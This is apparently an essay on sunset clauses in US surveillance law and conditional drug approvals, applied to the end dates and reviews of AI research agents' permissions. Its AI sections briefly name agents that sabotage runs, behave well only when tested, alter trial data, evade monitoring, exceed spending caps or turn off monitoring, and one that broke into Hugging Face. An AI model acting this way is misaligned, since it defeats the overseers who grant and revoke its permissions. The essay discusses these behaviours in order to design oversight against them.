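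Congress passed the law in 2008, and its renewals have produced all three outcomes. In 2012 Congress extended the law for five years without changing the powers. In 2018 Congress extended it for six years and added modest limits on searches. Before the 2024 renewal, a newly released court opinion showed that the FBI had searched for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Congress narrowly rejected a warrant requirement, but it made the FBI's internal approval rules legally binding and shortened the next term to two years.

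FBI searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Congress was not solely responsible for the drop, because the FBI had adopted the approval rules before they became law. The official count may also be too low. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* relays reports that the surveillance court objected in March 2026 to filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the approvals and records the law requires. If analysts kept no record of those searches, the count could have missed them.

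The two-year term was due to end on 20 April 2026. Republican leaders failed to get a five-year renewal through the House, and then an 18-month renewal that Donald Trump had demanded (NPR report, Michigan Public, 2026). Instead, the House passed an extension to 30 April in the middle of the night. The Senate approved it that morning by voice vote, which left no record of how each senator voted (PBS NewsHour, *Senate extends controversial surveillance program used by U.S. spy agencies*, 2026).

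On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* lists the bill's main changes, including monthly outside reviews of every FBI search for an American's data and criminal penalties for knowingly breaking the search rules. The bill had no warrant requirement, and House leaders didn't allow amendments on the floor. It also included an unrelated ban on the Federal Reserve issuing a digital currency.

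With no agreement in the Senate, Congress passed a second stopgap the next day, extending the power to 12 June. Both April extensions changed only the date, though members used some of the extra time to negotiate. Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) reports that they seemed to be moving towards a three-year deal with moderate reforms. Then Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's perceived enemies, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats refused to renew the power while he held the job. On 5 June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up the House bill, and on 11 June the House rejected another short extension. Section 702 expired the following day.

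Legislators had a reason to care who would control the power, but the lapse wasn't a judgment on how well Section 702 had worked. Some of the best evidence on that question was unavailable to the public because the government hadn't released the March ruling. In a fact sheet issued eight days after the ruling, the government claimed 98.9% compliance with the search rules and didn't mention the court's objections. It also missed a legal deadline in September to publish the ruling or a summary of it. An oversight board did publish a report that called Section 702 highly valuable, so Congress had some new evidence, mostly from one side of the argument.

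The expiry also changed little in practice. The surveillance court approves collection for a year at a time, and its last approval, on 17 March, remains valid until March 2027, so companies still have to comply. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that Congress provided for this in 2008. In November the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, told Congress that the lapse had not substantially reduced the amount of foreign communications collected.

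By early December, supporters were trying to restore Section 702 before the new Congress took office in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports a plan to put it in the annual defence bill, even though the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the programme. A member who wanted a warrant requirement might then have to vote against the whole defence budget to object. Trump has said he opposes renewal unless Congress also passes his elections bill. This is the bargaining that Gersen describes, but much of it is about subjects other than Section 702.

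### The Patriot Act powers that lapsed in 2020

Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and set many of its surveillance powers to expire in 2005. After a short extension, it made most of them permanent in 2006. The important exceptions were Section 215, which let the FBI demand business records and other "tangible things", and roving wiretaps, which can follow a suspect from one phone to another. Congress gave both a new end date, which it also applied to a 2004 "lone wolf" power for surveillance of foreign terrorism suspects with no known link to a foreign group.

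In 2011 Congress extended all three for four years without changes. The National Security Agency was already secretly using Section 215 to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, and many members knew little about this. As late as 2015 the government had never used the lone wolf power. A review based only on how often agents had used each power would have raised doubts about that one, but Congress kept renewing it along with the others.

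Edward Snowden's leaks revealed the phone records programme in 2013, so the next end date, in June 2015, came after two years of public argument and a federal appeals court ruling that the programme was illegal. The powers lapsed for about a day before Congress renewed them and ended the bulk collection. EFF, a digital rights group, notes that the intelligence agencies reported no disruption from the lapse.

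This is probably the best example of a sunset clause leading to real reconsideration, although the evidence came from a leak and a lawsuit rather than a review. The end date still mattered because supporters of the other powers needed the votes of bulk collection's opponents, who therefore didn't need a majority for outright repeal.

The powers came up again in March 2020, three months after the inspector general's report on the Carter Page applications. The House passed a three-year renewal with modest reforms but didn't let members amend it on the floor. Senators wanted to consider stronger changes, but the Senate passed a 77-day extension with no reforms, and the House left town without voting on it, according to EFF (2020). The powers expired on 15 March, when most people were focused on the pandemic.

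In May the Senate voted 77 to 19 to give independent advisers a larger role before the surveillance court, and then passed an amended renewal. The two chambers never agreed on a final text. A majority in each had voted to keep the powers with reforms, so neither chamber had judged them unnecessary. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) lists them as still expired a year later.

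This expiry had more effect than the one in 2026 because it applied to new investigations. The FBI could keep using the powers in investigations that began before the end date, or for offences that took place before it, but in other cases its authority to demand records went back to a narrower law from before 2001.

### When reconsideration was real

The table compares the main deadlines in the three cases.

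| Deadline | New evidence before the vote | What changed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| National emergencies, every year | Usually none | The date | Unchanged renewal |
| Patriot Act powers, 2011 | Little; bulk collection was still secret | The date | Unchanged renewal |
| Patriot Act powers, 2015 | Leaked documents and a court ruling | Bulk collection ended | Amendment, after a one-day lapse |
| Patriot Act powers, 2020 | Inspector general's report | No powers for new investigations | Expiry after the chambers failed to agree |
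| Section 702, 2024 | Court findings on FBI misuse | Binding search rules and a shorter term | Amendment |
| Section 702, April 2026 | Oversight report; court ruling still secret | The date, twice | Unchanged renewal |
| Section 702, June 2026 | The ruling was still secret | Almost nothing before March 2027 | Expiry, mostly on paper |

In both the 2015 and 2024 renewals, the agencies that used the powers couldn't renew them on their own. Well before the deadline, members had evidence from outside those agencies that the powers had been misused. Members could also vote for specific changes, so they didn't have to choose between keeping a power as it was and losing it.

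Presidents face none of this when they renew an emergency, which they can do with a notice. A head of research who could extend her own department's agent budget the same way would be in much the same position. She would have to make a better case to an independent approver who could approve the full budget, a smaller one or none.

The people deciding also need to see the evidence. In 2011 and 2026 the government had information that would have helped its critics, and it controlled whether that information became public. *The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets* (Manns, 2025) proposes that inspectors general check whether major federal regulations had the costs and benefits expected of them. It recommends a pilot study first, which is sensible because there is little evidence that such reviews work.

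It is less clear how painful a lapse should be. If a lapse would be disastrous, legislators will renew almost anything, and the threat of expiry isn't credible. In 2026, the year-long court approval made it safer for members to refuse a renewal they disliked. Demand Progress, an advocacy group that wants a warrant requirement, argued before the April deadline that warnings about agencies "going dark" were a tactic to take that leverage away. But the intelligence agencies also lost little by waiting for a better offer, because collection continued.

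Short extensions are useful only if someone uses the extra time to reconsider. Congress might have reached a deal in June if not for the Pulte appointment, so the April stopgaps weren't pointless. A company could allow one short extension of an agent's permission if reviewers name the evidence they are waiting for, and refuse a second unless that evidence has arrived.

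## Conditional drug approvals and how often they are withdrawn

For decades, drug regulators have granted some approvals that depend on later evidence. If a disease is serious and existing treatments are poor, a regulator may let a company sell a new drug before anyone knows whether it helps patients live longer or better. In return, the company must run further trials, and it can lose the approval if those trials fail. An AI company would make a similar bargain if it gave agents a larger chip-hour budget because their team promised more safety tests.

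### Two ways to approve a drug early

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created accelerated approval in 1992 in response to the AIDS epidemic. A company first shows that its drug affects a surrogate measure, which doctors can observe early and which is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. For a cancer drug, this is often the share of patients whose tumours shrink. The company must then complete a confirmatory trial, which tests whether patients actually benefit.

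If the trial succeeds, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one. If the trial fails, or the company delays it unreasonably, the FDA can ask the company to withdraw the drug, and can start formal proceedings if the company refuses. Many drugs have several approved uses, called indications, and the FDA can withdraw one and leave the others. An accelerated approval has no end date, so if the company never finishes the trial and the FDA does nothing, the drug stays on the market.

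The EU has granted conditional marketing authorizations since 2006, and each is valid for one year. *Commission Regulation (EC) No 507/2006* (2006) requires that the drug's known benefits outweigh its risks, that having the drug immediately be worth the risk of missing data, and that the company be likely to be able to supply those data later. To renew an authorization, the company must apply at least six months before expiry and report on the studies it owes. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses the application, and the European Commission decides.

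Only the EU authorization lapses by default, and only if the company fails to apply for renewal in time. A timely application keeps the authorization valid until the Commission reaches a decision. The rule is meant to stop drugs from leaving the market for reasons unrelated to public health. But it also means that once the company applies, the drug stays on the market unless officials act to remove it, much as in the US.

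### How often early approvals end

*30+ Years of Accelerated Approval*, an analysis by Friends of Cancer Research, a US advocacy group that supports the programme, counts 344 accelerated approvals from June 1992 to December 2024. Of these, 189 had converted to regular approval, 45 had been withdrawn and 110 were still open. Withdrawals made up 13% of all approvals and 19% of the 234 resolved ones. The final share could range from 13%, if all 110 open approvals convert, to 45%, if none does. It will probably be closer to 13%, because most of the open approvals were less than five years old and still within a normal period for a trial.

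The table compares this record with four narrower or European groups, whose sources appear below. The last column leaves out open cases.

| Group | Approvals | Converted | Withdrawn | Still open | Withdrawn, as a share of resolved cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, all uses, 1992–2024 | 344 | 189 | 45 | 110 | 19% |
| US, cancer uses, 1992–2022 | 167 | 102 | 31 | 34 | 23% |
| US, cancer uses, 2013–2017 | 46 | 29 | 10 | 7 | 26% |
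| EU, all medicines except vaccines, 2006–2022 | 71 | 33 | 3 | 35 | 8% |
| EU, cancer medicines, 2017–2022 | 26 | 10 | 2 | 14 | 17% |

The second row comes from *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, which followed the approvals until August 2024. The median time from approval was 3.1 years to conversion and 3.8 years to withdrawal.

A regulator's response to a failed confirmatory trial is more useful evidence of whether it is lenient than a low withdrawal rate, which, like a low refusal rate, can have other causes. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* identified eight non-cancer indications with a failed trial. The failure led to withdrawal in only one case, which took 136 months (more than 11 years). Three of the other seven were converted to regular approval because different trials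 had succeeded.

FDA cancer officials call an approval "dangling" if it remains in place after its confirmatory trial has failed to show a benefit. In *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*, Beakes-Read, Neisser and colleagues (2022), who worked for the drug company Amgen, defend the programme. Of 30 approvals that had been open for more than 3.2 years, they classed five as dangling, three as overdue and 22 as on time.

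However, 12 of those 22 were on time only because the FDA had accepted later dates, which it doesn't routinely publish. Some delays had good causes, such as the pandemic. But if the deadline moves with every delay, the "on time" label doesn't show how late the evidence is. The Pentagon had the same problem when it could measure cost overruns against a newly raised baseline.

Withdrawals seem to have become faster. Beakes-Read and colleagues report a median time to withdrawal of 10.4 years for approvals granted from 1992 to 2001, 9.7 years for the next decade and 3.5 years for 2012 to 2021. Part of this drop is an artefact, because a drug approved in 2012 or later could not have taken 10.4 years to withdraw by the end of 2021. Better evidence comes from a public meeting the FDA held in 2021 about six dangling cancer approvals. Companies then voluntarily withdrew four of them, so publicity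 alone may have some effect.

### Conversions without proof that patients benefit

Withdrawal figures also don't show whether conversions to regular approval were justified. In a 2024 study in *JAMA*, Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff examined 46 cancer indications that received accelerated approval from 2013 to 2017, which gave each at least five years for its confirmatory trial. Advisory Board's *Charted* reports that 29 converted, 10 were withdrawn and 7 still had trials under way. Only 20 of the 46 had shown an improvement in survival or quality of life, so at least nine of the 29 converted without showing either. OncLive notes that the study may have overestimated the benefit, partly because it relied on published results.

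The American Association for Cancer Research article *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* describes the evidence behind the wider study's 48 conversions to regular approval. Progression-free survival, the time a patient lives without the cancer getting worse, supported 44% of them. Overall survival supported 40%, and most of the rest relied on how many tumours shrank. One drug was converted even though its confirmatory trial was negative.

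These other measures can be legitimate. In a slow-growing cancer, patients may live for years and try several later treatments, so a trial might not show a survival difference even if the first drug helped. Cliff recommends collecting good quality-of-life data in such cases to help interpret the other results. John LaMattina, a former head of research at Pfizer, wasn't troubled by the findings, because some promising drugs will always fail their confirmatory trials. His reasoning explains the withdrawals well but doesn't account for the nine conversions.

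Conversions based on tumour shrinkage are harder to defend, because shrinkage is typically the evidence that justified early approval. Advisory Board reports that no conversions from 2013 to 2020 rested on response rates, the share of patients whose tumours shrink, but 37% of those from 2021 to 2023 did. Cliff points out that a patient can have a smaller tumour but terrible nerve damage, and be worse off overall.

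*Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* examined 38 drugs with accelerated approval and found that, for 61% of them, every confirmatory trial the FDA required had a surrogate as its main measure. A company could therefore meet the FDA's requirements without showing that patients lived longer or felt better.

In 62% of the conversions from accelerated to regular approval that Cliff and his colleagues examined, the regular approval covered a different use, often an earlier stage of treatment. This may help more patients, but nobody may ever find out whether the drug worked for the original group. Cliff also warns that at conversion the FDA loses a lot of its leverage to get further trials finished or withdraw the drug.

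Early approval has also extended patients' lives. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 179,000 people on Medicare, the US health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over, got cancer drugs early between 2012 and 2020. Early access gave them about 76,000 extra years of life, at an additional cost of $20.1 billion. Three approvals accounted for 68% of those years. About 45% of the patients took drugs for uses with a proven survival benefit, while 17% took them for uses whose approval was later withdrawn. Refusing all early approvals would have spared the second group some ineffective treatment, but it would have greatly harmed the patients who needed those three drugs.

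### Whether annual renewal removes more drugs

The EU's conditional authorizations expire yearly, but the EU does not appear to have removed more drugs than the US, as we would expect if the expiry date forced regulators to reconsider. The European Medicines Agency's *Conditional marketing authorisation*, a report on the first ten years, counts 30 authorizations by June 2016. Companies had withdrawn two for commercial reasons, and regulators had not revoked or suspended any.

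Manellari, Musazzi and colleagues extend the count to November 2022, leaving out vaccines, in *Marketing authorisations for unmet medical needs*. Of 71 authorizations, 33 had been converted to standard ones and three had been withdrawn. Only one of the three, for the cancer drug Lartruvo, was withdrawn because the drug didn't work. The record is similar for early approvals in Canada, where *Information about confirmatory studies required for new drugs conditionally approved* found that only one of 78 drugs had lost an indication because of negative studies.

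The EU's withdrawal rate for cancer medicines is closer to the US rate. *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)* (Urroz-Elizalde, Moraga-Alapont and colleagues, 2026) found that by March 2025, 10 of 26 conditionally approved medicines had converted to full approval and two had left the market. Withdrawals were 17% of resolved cases, compared with 23% for US cancer uses. With only 12 resolved EU cases, the difference means little.

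The comparison has other weaknesses. The EU figures count whole medicines, while the US figures count individual uses, which a company may give up more readily. The EMA may also have screened out more weak drugs at the start. By mid-2016 it had considered and rejected conditional authorization in 22 cases and accepted it in 30. The figures give no sign that annual renewal raised the rate of removal, but they don't prove that it had no effect.

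One likely reason is that renewal dates have little to do with when the evidence arrives. In the cancer study, the median deadline for the last required evidence was 3.95 years after authorization. A company would typically renew three times before then, submitting the first application after only six months of sales. Reviewers at those renewals often have no new trial result to judge.

Deadlines can also be pushed back. The thyroid cancer drug Caprelsa took more than ten years to go from conditional to full approval because its required study was repeatedly postponed. By March 2025, four of the 14 cancer medicines still under conditional approval were past their last listed deadline, one by three years. Regulators may have asked for more evidence in the meantime, so a passed deadline doesn't always mean the company broke its promise.

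EU removals of conditionally approved drugs after failed trials became more common from 2023. Pink Sheet's *EMA Recommends Revoking EU Approval For Novartis’s Sickle Cell Disease Drug* reports on Adakveo, whose confirmatory study didn't support the earlier results. Blenrep, Translarna and Ocaliva followed within about two years. Removals probably increased because the EU had granted many more conditional authorizations after 2016, and the trials for those drugs were now producing results. The annual renewal rule can't explain the change, since it had been in place since 2006.

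### Makena: four years from a failed trial to withdrawal

Makena was an injection meant to prevent premature birth in women who had already given birth prematurely. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in February 2011 because it had reduced the share of births before 37 weeks in an earlier trial. The company still had to show that the babies were healthier.

The confirmatory trial took until 2019. Many American women and their doctors were unwilling to risk a placebo when they could get the treatment anyway, so most of the roughly 1,700 participants were in other countries. In March 2019 the company announced that the drug had neither reduced premature births nor improved the babies' health. It then argued that the result might not apply to American women, who were on average at higher risk than the trial's participants. Early approval had made the trial harder to run and given the company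 a reason to dispute the result.

In October 2019, the FDA's outside advisers voted 9 to 7 for withdrawal. The seven who disagreed wanted to keep the drug on sale while the company ran another trial. In October 2020, the FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal, and the company used its right to ask for a hearing. According to Beakes-Read and colleagues, at the end of 2021 the FDA had granted the hearing but not scheduled it.

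The hearing took place in October 2022. The company and some doctors and patient advocates argued that withdrawal would leave women at high risk, particularly Black women, without an approved treatment. Advisers voted 14 to 1 against keeping Makena on the market, and the FDA withdrew it in April 2023, just over four years after the trial result. The company could legally sell the drug throughout that time, even though the FDA's own experts had concluded in 2020 that the evidence didn't support it. Under US law, that conclusion wasn't enough to take the drug off the market.

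### Translarna, Ocaliva and Blenrep

In Europe, the annual expiry date didn't prevent an even longer delay over Translarna, a treatment for the fatal muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The EU authorized it in 2014. A confirmatory trial missed its main goal in 2015, but the EMA supported renewal and asked for another trial, which also didn't confirm a benefit in its main group of patients. Manellari and colleagues found that the EU had renewed the authorization more than seven times by late 2022. *The challenges of access to innovative medicines with limited evidence* argues that conditional authorizations are barely reversible in practice, and puts the drug's cost at over €200,000 per patient a year.

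In September 2023 the EMA recommended against another renewal. Families and the manufacturer, PTC Therapeutics, campaigned to keep the drug. The Commission then asked the EMA to examine the data again, a step that Prescrire, an independent French drug journal, calls unusual. The EMA repeated its advice in mid-2024 and, after another appeal from the company, in October. The Commission refused renewal in March 2025. Because the company had applied for renewal on time, the authorization remained valid throughout those 18 months.

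The courts caused part of the delay in withdrawing Ocaliva, a drug for a rare liver disease. The EMA recommended ending its authorization in June 2024 because later evidence hadn't confirmed a benefit. In Citeline's *EU Ocaliva Withdrawal Recommendation Based On ‘Flawed’ Studies*, the head of Advanz Pharma, which sells the drug in Europe, argues that regulators relied too much on problematic trials and ignored data from everyday use. He also warns that thousands of patients would lose their treatment.

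The Commission revoked the authorization that summer, but the EU's General Court suspended the decision in September, then lifted the suspension in November. Lawyers quoted by Citeline said that to get the suspension, Advanz would have had to show a risk of serious and irreparable harm. According to Pink Sheet's *Advanz Pharma’s Ocaliva Loses EU Conditional Marketing Authorization*, the company planned to keep supplying the drug on a compassionate or named-patient basis, so people already taking it would not necessarily have to stop abruptly.

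The EU acted more quickly on Blenrep, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma. Its confirmatory trial failed in November 2022. The EMA advised against renewal in September 2023, and again that December after the company asked it to reconsider. Onco This Week's *EMA confirms recommendation for non-renewal of authorisation of multiple myeloma medicine Blenrep* reports that the EMA's cancer experts agreed the trial hadn't confirmed the drug's effectiveness, though most thought it could still help some patients. Blenrep left the EU market in early 2024.

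Blenrep left the US market first, although its approval there had no end date. Its manufacturer, GSK, agreed to withdraw it at the FDA's request within weeks of the failed trial. Ocaliva lost its EU approval first and remained on the US market until 2025. A company's willingness to withdraw a drug seems to have mattered at least as much as the expiry date.

Blenrep also shows that a drug can return after being removed. The European Medicines Agency's *Key figures in 2025* lists it among the medicines recommended for authorization that year, this time in combination with other drugs and on the basis of new trials. Refusing a renewal is easier to justify when the applicant can return with better evidence.

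### The 2022 US reform

In December 2022, while the Makena case was still open, Congress changed the rules for accelerated approval. The FDA may now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug. It must set conditions for the trial by the date of approval, which can include enrolment targets and a completion date. The company must report progress every six months. The reform also simplified withdrawal. A company can still explain its case, meet senior officials and appeal in writing, but it no longer gets a lengthy hearing like the one Makena's manufacturer received.

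The trial requirement addresses the recruitment problem in Makena's trial. Under draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA would generally consider a trial under way if it has started enrolling patients, has a realistic completion date and is progressing well enough to meet it.

Evidence from Europe modestly supports this approach. Manellari and colleagues found that medicines with a large late-stage trial already running when conditionally authorized took an average of 2.4 years to convert to full authorization, compared with 3.3 years for those that had submitted no such trial. But these averages include only medicines that converted, and a smaller share of the medicines with running trials had done so, possibly because some were newer.

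The FDA has already used the new approach to refuse a drug. In March 2024 it declined to approve odronextamab, Regeneron's lymphoma treatment. The company said the only obstacle was the state of enrolment in its confirmatory trials. Five months later, the EU gave the drug a conditional authorization. These decisions show the clearest difference between the two systems. The FDA wanted more assurance that the evidence would arrive, so American patients who might have benefited had to wait, while the EU relied on obligations after approval.

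Withdrawal can also be faster. An FDA spokesperson told the Associated Press that the changes let the agency withdraw accelerated approvals "more quickly" when appropriate (Medical Xpress, 2024). The FDA first used the new procedure against Pepaxto, another myeloma drug. The process took seven months, from the proposal in July 2023 to the final withdrawal in February 2024, compared with 30 months for Makena. But Pepaxto was an easier case, because its manufacturer had stopped selling it in the US in 2021 and few patients could have been depending on it.

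It is too early to judge the reform from conversion and withdrawal rates. Friends of Cancer Research reports that confirmatory trials and withdrawals have sped up, but its figures end in 2024. At the usual pace, a drug approved under the new rules in 2023 would only now be reaching a decision.

### What an AI company could copy

Evidence is easiest to obtain while the applicant is still waiting for approval. A team that asks for 3,000 chip-hours a week for its agents could start the required tests before it gets the budget, with named staff and compute set aside to finish them. If it promises to start them afterwards, it will have little reason to hurry, and nobody will want to switch the budget off again to see how the team does without it.

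The grant should also state which result would end the permission. If the team got the budget because its agents obeyed the spending cap in artificial tests, passing more of the same tests would be like confirming a cancer drug with another set of scans. The required evidence should come from the agents' real work, such as a researcher's judgment of which runs she would have refused. It should also cover the project and model that have the permission, since success on an easier project would not show whether the permission was justified.

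Reviews should happen when that evidence is due. If the tests need ten weeks, a review after four will probably produce a routine renewal. The record should keep the original deadline next to any revised one, so that an approver can see when a team is on its third extension. The Blenrep and Makena cases suggest that the company should also decide in advance who can end the permission and how many appeals the team gets, because the losing side will use every step available.

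Drugs can be tested in a confirmatory trial, but no comparable trial can establish that research agents are safe. In a drug trial, researchers can give the drug to one group of patients and a placebo to another, then count the deaths in each group. A company could give a larger budget to ten of twenty similar projects, chosen at random, and compare them after three months. This would be worth doing, and it would probably show whether the larger budget led to more wasted compute or more broken limits. It would be unlikely to detect an agent that sabotages one run in 100,000, or one that behaves well while it believes it is being tested. An agent, unlike a drug, might also alter the trial's data.

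An approved drug also keeps the same active substance, so a patient who takes it four years later gets what the trial tested. But an AI company may replace its model several times a year, and a three-month trial could end just as the model it tested goes out of use. Evidence that a company must supply as a condition of a permission therefore has to arrive within weeks, so it can answer only fairly simple questions.

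The case for early approval is also usually weaker for AI research automation than for drugs. Drug regulators accept missing data because some patients will die or become disabled before a full trial ends. An AI company that waits another month for evidence mostly loses time, unless the work would prevent serious harm.

The EU rule that a company must be likely to supply the missing data would be especially useful for AI research automation. As with safety cases, a team could plausibly meet this requirement for running agents on an isolated cluster with a capped budget, but not for letting agents design the next frontier model unsupervised, even if it promised to collect extensive evidence afterwards.

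## How long a permission should last and what happens when it ends

The request for 3,000 chip-hours a week had an end date of 30 June. Whether that is too far away depends mainly on how much the agents could change before then.

### How much agents improve during a term

One common measure of an agent's ability is its time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. In June 2026 Anthropic estimated that this horizon doubles roughly every four months. If the horizon doubles every *D* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*D*) during a permission that lasts *T* months. With *D* at four, that is a factor of 8 over a year, 2.8 over six months and 1.7 over three.

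Suppose an approver grants a permission when agents can do one-hour tasks half the time. A year later, the same permission would cover agents that can do eight-hour tasks. Those agents could carry out a full day's plan that the approver had expected people to break into steps and check, though they wouldn't necessarily be eight times as dangerous.

The four-month figure is uncertain. In January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, but 196 days over the full period since 2019 and 89 days since 2024. The choice among these estimates matters a lot for long permissions.

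| Length of permission | Growth if the horizon doubles every 196 days | Every four months | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4 times | 1.7 times | 2.0 times |
| 6 months | 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 4.1 times |
| 12 months | 3.6 times | 8 times | 17 times |

The estimate also depends on the choice of test tasks. METR's earlier, smaller set of tasks gave 165 days instead of 131 for the period since 2023. Even the larger set contained relatively few tasks that the newest models couldn't do. The full title of METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

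*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), tested a different weakness. METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although it had to estimate the time for tasks that no person completed. Allowing for errors of this kind changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is fairly reassuring for deciding how long a permission should last, because if every horizon is 2.3 times too long, the error cancels out when an approver compares one with another. The analyst couldn't rule out that more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks, which could distort the doubling time as well.

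Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubts that such benchmarks are a good guide to real research. Using company data, he calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Benchmark scores predict tasks 41 and 33 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October than the usual forecasts imply. If he is right, longer permissions would be safer than the table suggests.

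OpenAI's own figures look different at success rates below 50%. In October, its agents' success rate was 11 percentage points lower on four-to-eight-hour tasks than on two-to-four-hour ones, so doubling a task's length lowered success by roughly that much. Since March, success on both groups had risen by 22 or 23 points, equivalent to about two doublings of task length in seven months. This estimate is rough, and researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, but it is close to the four-month figure. An agent that gets past a spending cap one time in three is already a serious problem, so an approver should probably give these lower rates more weight than the 80% ones.

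### How long a review takes

A thorough review can take up much of a short permission period. METR's assessment of Anthropic took four researchers 11 weeks, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). If AI time horizons double every four months, they grow by about half in 11 weeks. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October, so the company's best model kept changing while METR was assessing it.

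METR partly dealt with this by examining new data until a week before publication. By contrast, METR's May review of Anthropic's February Risk Report didn't apply to the more capable Claude Mythos Preview.

Conclusions can also become outdated quickly. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, recounts that Anthropic said in its August risk report that its models had not produced two years of progress in one. METR's best guess for October was that the pace of progress had roughly doubled. Some of that difference reflects disagreement about the situation in August, but an approver who relied on the August report in October would still have been badly out of date.

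Evidence gets older during the review as well as during the permission. Let *R* be the length of the review and *g* the most growth in the time horizon that an approver will accept before looking again. If the reviewers collect their evidence at the start, the longest acceptable term is

*T* = *D* log₂ *g* − *R*.

If the approver will accept one doubling, the term is *D* − *R*. An 11-week review would leave a term of about 45 days with a four-month doubling time and 12 days with an 89-day one. A two-week review would leave about 108 and 75 days respectively, so three months is a reasonable term for a permission narrow enough to review in two weeks. The calculation will get harder if progress accelerates, because Chan and colleagues warn that people and institutions may not speed up along with AI.

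Very short terms also have drawbacks. If a company has 40 permissions and each renewal takes two working days, quarterly renewals would take 320 days of work a year, or about one and a half full-time reviewers. Monthly renewals would take 960 days, or more than four reviewers. A frontier company could staff either schedule, but a reviewer who saw nearly the same file every month would probably stop reading it closely. As with the EU's annual drug renewals, there would often be no new evidence to judge.

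Teams can keep their own reviews short if someone else regularly examines the whole company. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes plans to assess each company periodically, rather than single models. Reviewers of a chip-hour budget could then use METR's findings on monitoring, for example, without repeating the work. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic has said it is giving six METR staff employee-like access, which should also save time. But a company shouldn't make every renewal wait for METR. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that, because its capacity is limited, METR may measure a model long after release or skip it.

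### The intervals companies use now

The main published intervals range from three months to a year.

| Review | Interval | Growth at a four-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | 3 to 6 months | 1.7 to 2.8 times |
| Summaries of internal-use risk under California's SB 53 | 3 months by default | 1.7 times |
| Model reports under the EU Code of Practice, for a company's most capable models | At least every 6 months | 2.8 times |
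| Framework reviews under SB 53 | 1 year | 8 times |

The shorter intervals are close to what the formula gives, but agents keep all their permissions if a company misses one of these dates. The EU Code also calls for an earlier update when something seriously undermines the last assessment, such as a material change in the model's capabilities or a serious incident. That is sensible, because a lot can change in six months.

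### End dates, new models and incidents

The growth factors above apply when a permission covers whichever model the company is using. If the permission covers only one named version, most of that growth falls outside it. That version can still improve through better tools or by working in larger groups, but the big gains come when a new model replaces it.

Replacing the model should therefore end the permission, even if the new model looks similar. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. But the newer model was better at evading monitoring in some tests. A company that carried permissions over because most scores matched would have missed the difference most relevant to its safeguards. As with small budget increases, a company should compare each update with the version it approved.

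A permission still needs an end date because use can grow without a new model. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October at public prices, up 62% from September. At the 90th percentile, daily usage more than doubled to $23,000. A permission granted in September might have covered much more work by October, with no obvious event to prompt a review.

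An incident should end a permission immediately, because it may show that the approver was wrong. The company should define in advance what counts as an incident, such as an agent exceeding the spending cap, turning off monitoring or reaching systems without permission. Sarma and colleagues point out that research agents have insider-level access to a lab's most sensitive code, data and models, and that someone who compromised one could subtly influence future AI systems. An outsider taking control of an agent should therefore count as an incident, even if the agent had behaved perfectly until then.

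| What goes wrong | Fixed end date | New-model rule | Incident rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stronger model inherits the budget | Ends it late | Ends it at once | No effect unless harm follows |
| Use grows far beyond what the approver expected | Ends it late | No effect | No effect unless harm follows |
| Agents exceed the spending cap | Ends it late | No effect | Ends it once somebody notices |
| Nobody notices an incident | Prompts a search of the logs | No effect | No effect |

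A company needs all three rules, and the permission should end as soon as any one of them is triggered. The incident rule is the easiest to undermine, because a team that would lose its budget after an incident has a reason not to look for one. The people who run the monitoring should declare incidents, and the team shouldn't be able to overrule them.

An investigation is likely to take weeks. METR's *Featured Research* lists a "brief" investigation, dated 26 August, of the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July.

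### Permissions that outlive their end date

An end date has little effect if the permission continues while a renewal application is pending. US federal agencies have followed a rule of this kind since the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. Under section 558(c), if the holder of a licence for a continuing activity makes a "timely and sufficient" application for renewal, the licence does not expire until the agency makes a final decision.

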